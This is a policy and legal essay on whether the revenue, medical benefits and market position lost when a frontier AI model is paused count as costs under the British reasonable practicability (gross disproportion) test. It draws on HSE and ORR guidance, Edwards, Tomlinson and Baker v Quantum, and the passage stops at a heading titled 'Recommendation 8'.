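# Whether the Forgone Benefits of Delaying or Withholding an AI Model Count as Costs under the Gross Disproportion Test

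## The reasonable practicability test and the three losses claimed from a pause

British health and safety law uses the reasonable practicability test to decide how far a firm must go in reducing a risk. The firm has to take a safety measure unless the sacrifice involved, in money, time and trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test developed around coal mines and factories. In the past few years, researchers have suggested using it, or the safety documents that go with it, for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day.

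A developer can pause a dangerous model by training it later, releasing it later, releasing it to fewer people, or withholding it permanently. A pause may remove a lot of risk, but it also brings losses. People who argue against pausing cite three: the developer's lost revenue, the medical and scientific benefits the model would have brought, and the market position that rivals gain in the meantime. The more of these losses count as sacrifice, the easier it is for a developer to refuse a pause.

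### The duties and the two scales

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts general duties on every employer. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them, so far as is reasonably practicable, to run their undertakings so that other people whom the work may affect "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". In 1993, in a case about the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so a breach does not require anyone to have been in actual danger.

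Lawyers shorten "so far as is reasonably practicable" to SFAIRP. Engineers and risk specialists more often use ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, treats both terms as requiring the same tests, but formal legal proceedings must use the phrase in the legislation.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Mr Edwards, a timberman at a colliery, died when part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him. CASCAIDr (2017), a legal advice charity, records that a latent defect in the side caused the fall. His widow sued. According to *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of training slides on the case, the duty at issue came from the Coal Mines Act 1911, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

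Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that the necessary precautions would involve. The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

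Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, a defendant accused of breaching one of these duties must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked for this burden of proof to be reversed in criminal cases. The minister, Harold Walker, replied that defendants would already have considered what was practicable, since their duty required it (Hansard, 1975). A firm that has never done the computation is therefore in a poor position when asked to show it.

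HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a primer for new staff, describes the result as a presumption in favour of the safety measure. In its two extreme examples, spending £1 million is obviously grossly disproportionate if it spares five staff bruised knees, and obviously proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

### The disproportion factor

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth taking if its benefits exceed its costs, but the reasonable practicability test can require a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses how far they can exceed them as a number, the disproportion factor. The firm divides the cost of the measure by the money value of the harm it prevents, and may refuse the measure if the result is greater than the factor.

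The factor can be anything above 1. HSE has no formula for it but believes that it should rise with the size of the risk. There is no authoritative case law on whether it should.

The checklist works through an example of how much a company should spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The chance of an explosion is about 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE puts a money value on each casualty, in 2003 prices, and multiplies by the yearly chance and by the 25 years.

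| Harm from one explosion | People | Value each | Value × chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

A more direct way to do the same sum is to multiply the harm from the explosion, about £37.1 million, by its 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over the plant's life, which gives about £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely for an accident this serious, so the company might reasonably have to spend around £93,000. The company has to justify using a smaller factor.

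This is a coarse screening method that ignores inflation and does not discount future costs and benefits to present values. HSE also warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and that exceeding the limit by less than that factor is not compelling evidence against a measure. If the fix for the plant cost £200,000, which is about 21 times the benefit and roughly double the limit, the company would still not have a convincing case for refusing it. Nor can a calculation of this kind justify an intolerable risk, whatever its result.

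The example also shows how much the result depends on probability. If the explosion that could kill 150 people had the chemical plant's odds, the expected deaths would be valued at about £50,000 over 25 years. A disproportion factor of 10 would raise the limit to about £500,000, half of the £1 million judged "obviously proportionate" in the primer. That judgement holds only if the explosion is more likely than this, or if the injuries add a lot to the total. For frontier AI, the probability is disputed. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

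### What the calculation leaves out

The table has a row for each kind of injury but no row for the chemicals the plant produces, so the answer is £93,000 whether the plant makes cancer drugs or nail varnish. The test compares the cost of a measure with the risk it removes, and does not count the good that the activity does.

This usually makes no difference, because a relief valve or a thicker wall leaves the plant running and customers still get their chemicals. It matters when a safety measure works by interrupting output. HSE lets a firm count some of its own lost production as part of the sacrifice, but not costs that fall on other people. Pausing an AI model interrupts output in this way, and many people may be waiting for that output.

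"Pause" covers several decisions. A developer may delay training, which also delays everything that depends on the model. It may finish the model but delay release, perhaps while its own staff continue to use it. It may release the model only to chosen customers, or switch off its riskier functions for the general public. Or it may withhold the model indefinitely.

These options address different risks. Delaying release protects the public from misuse of the model, but does little about a model that causes trouble inside the developer's own systems. Delaying training addresses both risks for as long as the delay lasts. The costs also differ, since a restricted release can keep the most valuable customers, while indefinite withholding may lose all of them.

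The losses themselves fall on different people.

**Revenue.** The developer itself would lose the subscription and usage fees that the model would have earned. Of the three losses, this is the closest to the "money, time or trouble" in *Edwards*. A delay may only postpone some of this revenue.

**Medical and scientific benefits** go mostly to third parties, such as patients who would have had a treatment sooner. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites OECD reports that AI could free up healthcare staff's time and bring services to people who live hours from the nearest facility. This category also includes wider economic gains. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) uses OECD estimates to suggest that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and leave the economy up to £400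 billion larger after ten years. Those figures cover AI as a whole over a decade. Holding back one model for a few months would put only a small part of those gains at stake, and even less if customers could use a competitor's model instead.

**Market position.** A developer that pauses may lose customers, staff and influence to one that does not. Smith (2026) raises a national version of this worry in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that Britain needs fast access to the best models to stay competitive and to fix security holes before attackers use them. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of model releases reached the UK later than the US or not at all. The figure for the EU was 11%. These figures show that delays happen, but they don't measure what anyone lost as a result.

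There are three main views on how to treat these losses. British regulators count only the duty holder's own costs, here the AI developer's. Reformers want to count society's losses too. Others would leave the value of an activity out of the test and settle it in a separate public decision about whether the activity's risks are tolerable.

### Proposals to use the test for AI

Most of the interest so far has been in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer or operator writes the case, and in some industries a regulator must accept it before granting a licence. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, the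 railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

A review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft drew attention to safety cases that had become mere paperwork, and critics point out that there is little solid evidence that safety cases work.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers write safety cases before major decisions such as releasing a model, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. A safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, much as section 40 puts the burden of proof on the defendant. The paper also describes three bands of risk common in other industries: risk that nobody may take, risk that the operator must reduce as low as reasonably practicable, and risk that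 needs no further work. A safety case can therefore include the reasonable practicability test, although the proposal does not depend on it.

The AI field has already taken up some of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks. But developers mostly decide what risk to accept by using capability thresholds, where a certain level of ability in the model triggers extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists ALARP among the established techniques and contrasts it with these thresholds. A threshold sets when the developer should act, but not how much the developer should be willing to give up.

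Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, come closest to proposing the test itself. They observe that if releasing a model carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite, and so does the risk. They respond by applying ALARP, under which a developer might release the model anyway once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

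If the risk is infinite, no finite sacrifice could ever be grossly disproportionate to it, so somebody still has to put a finite figure on the catastrophe before the test can yield any result other than a requirement to keep reducing the risk. The paper's short passage on ALARP also doesn't specify what would count as the sacrifice, and neither does HSE's guidance for new technology. Where there is no established good practice, HSE expects the firm to go back to first principles and compare the risk with the sacrifice, but the firm can do this only if it already knows what the sacrifice includes.

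*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) shows how easily the test changes in a new field. It applies the test to complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical engineering. Its definition of ALARP requires reducing risk until any further reduction would be "disproportionate to benefits gained", without the word "gross". It also includes downstream benefits in its measure of model risk, so that engineers can compare approaches. That may well be a sensible way to choose between engineering models, but it differs from HSE's calculation for the chemical plant, which did not include the value of the product.

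### The legal position in December 2026

No UK law specifically applies the reasonable practicability test to the release of a frontier model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November 2026 that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of any definition of acceptable risk and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. It suggested five approaches that may be needed together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

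Section 3 of the 1974 Act covers any employer's undertaking, and nothing in its wording excludes software, so a prosecutor might try it against a developer in Britain whose model put people's health or safety at risk. Section 6, which covers people who design or supply articles for use at work, seems to fit less well because it requires an article to be safe when someone is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it, which is language for machines. No court appears to have applied either section to the release of an AI model. The committee also notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

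New legislation does not look close. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill which, according to Smith, would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. These powers would fall short of a duty to reduce risk. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. His reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that a law Britain passed alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas.

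That is an argument from forgone benefits against a safety rule. No British statute specifies how much weight a minister or developer should give it when the safety measure is a pause. Anyone who applies the *Edwards* test to a pause is borrowing it from another field and has to decide what would count as a cost.

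## The regulators' view that only the developer's own losses count

For factories and railways, British safety regulators count only the firm's own losses as costs of a safety measure. HSE's cost-benefit checklist tells inspectors to leave out costs that fall on anyone else, such as members of the public. But when the firm adds up the measure's benefits, it has to include the reduction in risk to its workers, the public and the wider community.

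The rule dates from at least July 2004, when HSE used the same wording in a draft. If a court applied it to a pause, an AI developer could count its lost subscription sales, but not the extra months a patient waited for a drug the model would have helped to find.

### Passengers on a slower train

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, follows the same rule. Its main example resembles an AI pause more than HSE's chemical plant does, because the safety measure makes a service worse for its users.

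Suppose an operator makes a stretch of line safer by running its trains more slowly. Under ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA) in support of safety-related investment* (2016), the operator may count the revenue it loses and any compensation it pays as costs. It may not count the passengers' inconvenience, or what they spend on other transport, unless the operator bears that cost itself. But it must count any reduction in risk to passengers as a benefit.

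In a worked example in the same document, a hypothetical safety scheme costs £5 million and saves the equivalent of 0.6 lives a year for ten years. After adjusting for tax, financing and the timing of the payments, ORR puts the costs at £6.67 million and the benefits at £9.04 million, and would expect the operator to go ahead. The scheme in ORR's example delays nobody. If it also delayed passengers, and their lost time was worth £20 million, ORR's two figures would stay the same, but the total cost to everyone would be £26.67 million, almost three times the benefit.

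On this view, other people's losses count only when the duty holder has to pay compensation for them. When Network Rail, which runs the main-line tracks, closes a line for engineering work, its contracts require it to compensate train operators for lost revenue and some costs. Network Rail may count that compensation because it is the company's own cost. If a passenger misses a job interview because of the closure and gets no compensation, that loss is not counted.

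ORR restated all this in February 2025, when it merged its cost-benefit advice into a more general document, *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025). The passenger example is almost unchanged. The new document is mostly a merger of two existing ones, so it is weak evidence that ORR reconsidered the rule.

Responsibility for the detailed advice is also moving to the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body. RSSB explained in *From risk to return* that ORR was withdrawing its own guidance in this area so that RSSB's could become the definitive source.

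### The 2008 consultation

At least in rail, a regulator has had to defend the rule in public only once, in a consultation that ran from November 2007 to January 2008. ORR had taken over railway safety from HSE in 2006, along with HSE's cost-benefit guidance. It proposed some revisions, received 15 responses, and published its answers in *Internal Guidance on Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) in Support of Safety-Related Investment* (2008).

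Passenger Focus, then the national watchdog for rail passengers, objected to the asymmetry directly. If the calculation includes benefits to third parties, it wrote, "it seems odd" to leave out their costs. It also had a practical complaint. Changing a train might cost its owner, its operator and the company that maintains it, and only one of those might be the duty holder. (Oddly, Passenger Focus is missing from ORR's list of respondents, although ORR quotes it at several points.)

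Network Rail made a narrower request, asking ORR to accept that a duty holder might sometimes consider the costs to companies it has contracts with.

ORR turned both down. It told Network Rail that duty holders should count all appropriate costs to themselves, including compensation, "but not costs to others". It told Passenger Focus that ORR's approach was "correct and consistent with the legal test", because the assessment compares net costs to duty holders with safety benefits to society.

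That last clause only describes what Passenger Focus was complaining about. It doesn't explain why the law would require the comparison to be done that way, and the reply to Network Rail gives no reason.

ORR did offer two further arguments elsewhere in the document, in response to other people's complaints, and either might have helped.

Lloyd's Register, which assesses and certifies engineering, wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". Passenger Focus pointed out that *Edwards* was older than the 1974 Act and used loose terminology. ORR replied that *Edwards* was still the law, and that Parliament would have chosen different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. This is a good reason to keep the word "gross", but it does little to settle whose costs to count, since Parliament didn't spell that out either.

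The other argument came up in a dispute about discount rates, which are used to convert future sums to their present value. A respondent from the tram sector wanted to use commercial rates. ORR insisted on public-sector rates because the law requires safety spending for the benefit of society, not just the parties to a commercial decision. That explains why a rail company must count the safety of people it has no contract with. But if the purpose is to benefit society, Passenger Focus's question is harder to answer, because lost time and higher fares are losses to society too.

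### A better defence of the asymmetry

ORR could have given a stronger answer. Under its guidance, third parties' safety counts but their other interests do not, whether a measure helps or harms those interests. If a new signalling system made trains both safer and faster, the operator could not count passengers' saved time as a benefit, because ORR recognises only improvements in health and safety. The rule is therefore less one-sided than Passenger Focus suggested.

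This view fits the purpose of the 1974 Act. Section 3 is about exposing people to risk, and does not oblige anyone to provide trains, chemicals or software. On this reading, how much the law can demand of the person creating a danger depends on what that person would lose by stopping, not on whether the country would be better off overall.

However, preventing some third-party losses other than injuries does count as a benefit of a safety measure. HSE's guidance for inspectors of major hazards, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, includes savings to the emergency services among the benefits of reducing risk. Elsewhere HSE adds the benefits of avoiding evacuations, food bans and restrictions on land use. If a chemical release would stop a farmer selling milk, preventing that financial loss counts in favour of a safety measure, but the same loss would not count against the measure if the measure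 itself caused it.

The same thing happens inside the value of preventing a fatality, the official sum for one statistical death avoided. In the figures that ORR used in 2016, this value was £1,640,134, of which £563,822 was lost output, meaning the work that the dead person would have done. About a third of the value is therefore economic. Applying this approach to AI would give a strange result. If a model caused the death of a cancer researcher, a standard allowance for lost work would count in favour of pausing it, but work lost because the pause set back a living cancer researcher at another institution would not count.

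A regulator could reply that evacuations and lost output are consequences of the accident, and that the test is supposed to measure the whole harm an accident would do. That is fair, but a regulator who says this concedes that the test distinguishes the consequences of accidents from the consequences of precautions. That distinction is harder to justify than one between safety and convenience.

### Ability to pay

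Some of the duty holder's own financial difficulties don't count either. HSE refuses to consider whether a particular firm can afford a measure, or whether a particular project would remain financially viable, because, it says, it must offer firms "a level playing field". A £50,000 guard counts as a £50,000 cost whether the factory is rich or struggling. Excusing the struggling factory would leave its workers with less protection and give it an advantage over competitors that had bought the guard.

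The Australian rail regulator, ONRSR, whose statute also refers to gross disproportion, takes this reasoning to its conclusion. Its *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) states that a firm that cannot afford a reasonably practicable control should not carry on the activity that creates the risk.

For an AI developer, this means that a loss of £100 million counts as £100 million, whether the developer is part of a huge technology company or has six weeks of cash left. The developer also could not object that after a pause its model would never earn back what it cost to train. The lost sales count, but they do not count for more because they make the project unprofitable.

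A pause that bankrupts the developer also eliminates all of its later revenue, and it is hard to say whether that loss is part of the sacrifice or only shows that the firm couldn't afford the measure. HSE doesn't address this, but its reasoning suggests the second answer. If a better-funded company would have survived the same pause, the later losses come from the state of the developer's finances.

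This view can still favour developers with higher revenue, because lost revenue counts as a cost. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, but one expects to earn £100 million a month and the other £1 million. A month's delay costs the first developer up to a hundred times as much, so it has a much stronger argument for refusing. Sometimes a difference in risk will offset this advantage, since a model with more customers gives more people the opportunity to misuse it. But if the danger is that the model escapes control during testing, before it has any customers, the developer with higher expected revenue gets more leeway for the same risk.

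### Why regulators might be right

The best legal argument for the rule is the wording of *Edwards*. Lord Justice Asquith described a computation "made by the owner", which is most naturally read as weighing the owner's own sacrifice. Shoring up the roadway might well have delayed somebody's coal, but the passage that HSE quotes doesn't mention coal customers, so anyone who wants to count their losses has to read them into it. The wording isn't conclusive, though, because Asquith refers to the sacrifice "involved in the measures" and never says whose it is.

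There is also a moral argument for this view. At HSE's value for a death and a disproportion factor of 10, a firm might have to spend up to about £13.4 million to prevent one death. Suppose a measure that would prevent one costs the firm very little but causes each of a million customers £14 worth of inconvenience. If their inconvenience counted, the sacrifice would be £14 million and the firm could refuse. A worker would then face a fatal risk so that a million people could avoid a minor nuisance, and firms with more popular products could impose greater risks.

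The duty-holder-only rule prevents that trade. It is most persuasive when the losses it excludes are small and spread over many people, such as the delay from a late train. It is less persuasive when those losses are large and fall on a few people, and the medical case against pausing AI depends on losses like these, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment.

Claims made under this rule are also easier to check. HSE wants its inspectors to challenge costs that look extraneous or excessive, and they can compare a claim for lost production with the firm's accounts and order books. They would find it much harder to check a claim from a developer that took a national forecast of AI's economic benefits, attributed some fraction of it to its next model, and entered the result as the cost of a six-month delay. The developer would know far more about the model than the inspector and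 would have an incentive to choose a high number.

This advantage applies only to the cost side of the comparison. The developer or the regulator would still have to estimate the chance that the model causes a disaster, with no accounts to check the estimate against. Even in rail, where the risks are familiar and the cost rules are narrow, ORR found in 2025 that companies were testing reasonable practicability inconsistently. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) describes the training and tools that the industry has introduced since. Network Rail has used its new cost-benefit tool on three recommendations from accident investigators. It accepted two on managing trees and vegetation, and decided that changes to existing train protection equipment were not reasonably practicable. Those decisions concerned known equipment and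 hazards, and a pause in releasing a new kind of AI model would be much harder to assess with such a tool.

The final question is who should make these decisions. Anson Jack, then a director at RSSB, separates three kinds of decision in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (Jack, 2017): what a company must do to meet its legal duty, what it chooses to do for commercial reasons, and what the government decides as policy. Companies do not have to predict the political reaction to a disaster, because elected governments have the mandate to respond to public concern.

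Jack's example is the 1999 regulations that required a form of train protection across the main-line network, although a cost-benefit analysis did not show that the companies' existing duty required it. By the same logic, ministers, not a company, should decide whether the public's interest in a product outweighs somebody's safety. A developer that weighed the public benefits of its own model would be judging a question in which it has a large financial stake.

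### How much authority the rule has

The rule is regulatory guidance, not law. HSE says it publishes its guidance "in the interests of openness" to set out the approach its inspectors use, and would not expect the average duty holder to read it. ORR also labels its documents internal guidance. HSE accepts that the courts make the final decision on whether a firm has complied, and that they have given little guidance on what the test means and no authoritative guidance on which factors decide whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. Jack reports the same shortage of rulings for the railways.

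A more recent judgment leaves room for a broader view. In 2011 the Court of Appeal heard joined appeals by Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia against convictions under the 1974 Act. According to SHP, a health and safety magazine, the court said that what is reasonably practicable depends on all the circumstances, including the risk, the gravity of the injury, and "the implications of suggested methods of avoiding it".

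"Implications" is a broad word, so a developer's lawyer could argue that it includes any delay a pause causes to a medicine. The prosecution could answer that the court was speaking generally and was not deciding whose losses to count. Neither argument is obviously wrong, though the developer would bear the burden of proof.

The guidance may matter more in practice than its legal status suggests. Firms deal with inspectors long before any case reaches the Court of Appeal, and HSE bases enforcement on its view of the law. If Parliament gave an AI regulator the same test without defining the sacrifice, that regulator would probably start with what HSE and ORR already do.

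The rule also sets only a minimum. When a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate, ORR says the measure is not reasonably practicable "on safety grounds alone", but that a company may still adopt it for commercial, moral or political reasons. An AI developer could therefore choose to pause even if it could lawfully refuse. Its choice would not necessarily raise the standard for others, since ORR says that going beyond the duty does not necessarily change what is reasonably practicable.

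### Revenue, patients and market position under the rule

Lost revenue is the simplest case. ORR counts revenue lost to slower trains, and HSE counts business losses from a shutdown made solely to put a safety measure in place. A developer could therefore count the fees it loses during a pause, minus any savings, but sales that are only postponed would count for much less. It could also count the cost of extra testing and, under ORR's approach, the interest on money borrowed to pay for it.

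Compensation would also count. If the developer had promised a hospital group access by a certain date and owed it a refund for being late, the refund would be part of the sacrifice, but the hospital group's losses beyond the refund would not. Developers could therefore enlarge the sacrifice by signing contracts with heavy penalties for delay. A regulator would have grounds to resist this, because HSE accepts only costs that are necessary for the measure and expects the firm to justify them.

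Counting the developer's lost revenue also counts a small part of what other people gain from the model. A drug company that pays £1 million for access presumably expects to gain more than that. The calculation includes the developer's lost fee but excludes the rest of the drug company's gain and all of the benefit to its patients.

The result can be perverse. Suppose two models pose the same risk, but one writes advertisements and earns £50 million a month, while the other helps malaria researchers and is free. Pausing the advertising model would be a large sacrifice for its developer, and pausing the malaria model would be almost none, so the rule would require the second pause much more readily. A defender of the rule could say that this comes from counting revenue at all, and that people exposed to a risk deserve the same protection whatever the product is for. But HSE and ORR do count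 revenue, so their test is less likely to require a pause when a product earns more.

So the medical and scientific benefits don't count, at least as part of the sacrifice. The exclusion covers every cost to other parties, however serious. But ORR's examples are inconvenience and the price of alternative transport, which don't suggest that it was considering delays that cause deaths. A developer might try to avoid the exclusion by arguing that delayed treatment is itself a risk to health, so the harm to patients belongs on the risk side of the test. HSE has a rule for measures that transfer risk from one group to another, but whether it covers this case is a separate question.

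Lost market position is harder to classify. If customers leave for a rival during a pause and never return, the developer itself bears the loss, so the duty-holder rule does not exclude it. But HSE mentions market share only as something an accident might damage, and even then does not require firms to consider it. When a developer warns that its pause would let a less careful rival or another country take the lead, it is describing a harm to the public, which the regulators would not count as a cost.

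## The reformers' view that society's losses should count too

Reformers first argue from economics that a cost is real whoever bears it, so a test that counts only the company's share of the costs can require measures that do more harm than good.

Suppose that delaying an AI model for six months would prevent expected harm worth £100 million. The delay would cost the developer £50 million, and it would cost hospitals, laboratories and other users £450 million in work they could not do. Under the regulators' rule, which counts only the developer's loss, the delay looks worthwhile because it costs half as much as the harm it prevents. If everyone's losses count, it costs five times as much. Without the delay, the developer and its users could in principle pay the people at risk the full £100 million and still be £400 million better off than with it. The gap would be wider if delaying advanced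 AI also led to deaths, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues it does.

Treasury guidance already tells officials to count costs and benefits to society as a whole when they assess a new regulation. Ministers could therefore reject a rule because of costs that a company has to ignore when deciding for itself whether to take the same measure.

Kingman and Vadera (2026) explain in *Taming Leviathan* that uncounted costs build up because government departments face constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall outside their budgets, on businesses, consumers and public services. The paper is about government rules in general, not the reasonable practicability test, but an inspector who asks for a longer shutdown is in a similar position, since somebody else pays for it.

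Even so, counting everyone's losses would not by itself let the developer in the example refuse the delay, because whether it may refuse also depends on the disproportion factor.

| | Only the developer's £50m counts | Everyone's £500m counts |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 (limit £1,000m) | Delay required | Delay required |
| Factor of 1 (limit £100m) | Delay required | Developer may refuse |

Reformers tend to propose both changes together, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the other. Someone could agree that patients' losses are real and still want a wide margin before a company may refuse a measure that saves lives, because the compensation in the example is imaginary and nobody can compensate the dead.

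The most developed British proposal comes from nuclear power. The economist John Fingleton led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, he told the prime minister that regulators and operators have no incentive "to maximise social benefits or minimise social costs" (Fingleton, 2025).

His safety examples don't quite support that point. In one, inspectors questioned how a proposed reactor would handle its spent fuel, and one of the alternatives needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. In another, designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Both may well be wasteful, but the companies themselves faced the costs, so the existing test would already have let them refuse. Fingleton himself describes the spent-fuel alternatives as grossly disproportionate. The test does leave out the value to everyone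 else of having low-carbon electricity sooner.

### Social value in the law of negligence

Reformers also have a legal argument, which starts with negligence, the civil law that lets people sue for injuries caused by carelessness. To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, courts consider how likely an injury was, how bad it might be, and what it would have cost to prevent. They may also consider the value of the defendant's activity.

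An early statement of this view came from Lord Justice Asquith, who later gave the leading judgment in *Edwards*. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), the Court of Appeal held that a wartime ambulance driver was not negligent for turning right in a left-hand-drive vehicle that made signalling difficult, because the country needed ambulances. Asquith said that limiting every train to five miles an hour would prevent accidents, but "our national life would be intolerably slowed down".

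Three years later, in *Edwards*, he described the sacrifice as money, time or trouble and did not mention national life. A reformer could say that he took the wider point for granted, while a regulator could say that he knew how to include the public's interest and chose not to. The regulator's reading has some support, because in *Edwards* he was interpreting a safety statute.

The courts have also distinguished between kinds of benefit. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a fire crew rushed a heavy jack to a woman trapped under a vehicle, using a lorry that wasn't equipped to carry it, and the jack injured a fireman. He lost his claim, but Lord Justice Denning said he would have won against a commercial business with no emergency, because making a profit is very different from saving life. An AI developer relying on these cases would therefore have a stronger argument if it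 cited benefits to patients rather than lost subscription fees.

The best-known modern authority is *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003). John Tomlinson, aged 18, dived in shallow water at a lake in a country park, hit his head on the bottom and broke his neck. The council had put up signs forbidding swimming, but people ignored them. It had also planned to cover the lake's beaches with soil and plants, but had not yet done so.

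The House of Lords ruled for the council. Lord Hoffmann said that a court must balance the likelihood and seriousness of injury against the cost of precautions and "the social value of the activity which gives rise to the risk". Planting over the beaches would have taken them from the many families who used them safely. Those families were not parties to the case and the council would not have owed them compensation, so their loss was of the kind that HSE and ORR leave out.

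However, Lord Hoffmann's second reason, that adults should generally be free to take obvious risks, helps an AI developer much less. Tomlinson had chosen to dive, but people harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not have agreed to the release of the model that made it possible.

Parliament put part of this reasoning into section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, when politicians were worried about a "compensation culture". A court deciding whether a defendant should have taken a precaution may consider whether requiring it might "prevent a desirable activity from being undertaken at all". The court may also consider whether the requirement might limit the extent of the activity or how it is carried out, or discourage people from helping to run it. A typical worry was that teachers would stop taking children on school trips.

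Section 1 covers claims in negligence and for breach of statutory duty, but not prosecutions. Nobody can sue for a breach of the general duties in sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act. So reformers need a further argument to bring social value into the reasonable practicability test.

### What the judges said in *Baker v Quantum*

The reformers rely on the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011). Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where the noise averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over a working day from 1971 to 1989. An official code of practice recommended a limit of 90. She lost some of her hearing and sued for negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

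In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had said that an employer could refuse a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between the burden and the risk. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss". He said the statute required the employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable".

Fingleton quotes Lord Mance as saying this about the phrase "gross disproportion", and Nail (2025) in effect does the same in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon. But Lord Mance was criticising the phrase "substantial disproportion". The difference may not matter much logically, since a statute that doesn't require a substantial disproportion can hardly require a gross one, but it does weaken the remark as authority. Lord Mance noted that Smith had relied on comments in two older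 cases, one of them presumably *Edwards*, and he stopped short of saying that *Edwards* was wrong.

There is also reason to doubt that the remark binds anyone. Lower courts must follow the reasoning that a higher court needed to reach its decision, but anything else the judges say is only persuasive. The majority had already decided that the factory was safe by the standards of its time so, as Lord Mance said, they did not need to decide what was reasonably practicable.

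The other judges did not clearly agree with him on this point either. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before the "gloss" remark but not the remark itself, and quoted *Edwards* without criticism. Lord Saville agreed with both of them, so his position on the remark is unclear. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented and would have held the employers liable, because providing ear protection was reasonably practicable. Fingleton acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding, but given how the judges divided, it probably isn't.

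The paragraphs Lord Dyson did adopt are more useful to reformers, although neither Fingleton nor Nail relies on them. In the first, Lord Mance said the criteria for reasonable practicability "must on any view very largely reflect" those for the ordinary duty of care. If the statutory test uses much the same criteria as negligence, and negligence courts may weigh social value, there is a case for weighing it under the statutory test too. Two judges clearly supported the first step, and Lord Saville probably did.

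In the second paragraph, Lord Mance discussed *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), in which a roof fall killed a miner. Lord Keith doubted in that case that an employer's duty could depend solely on comparing the risk with the sacrifice in money, time or trouble. Lord Reid considered, among other things, whether propping up the roof would give miners a false sense of security. So more factors are relevant than those listed in *Edwards*.

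Still, none of the added factors was a benefit to the public. Lord Mance listed the nature, gravity and imminence of the risk, and the nature and proportionality of the precautions. A court would have to go further than *Baker* to count a patient's delayed medicine as a cost, though it might be willing to. Soon after the judgment, Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future*, thought *Baker* could affect how courts read duties in other old statutes.

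### Recommendation 8

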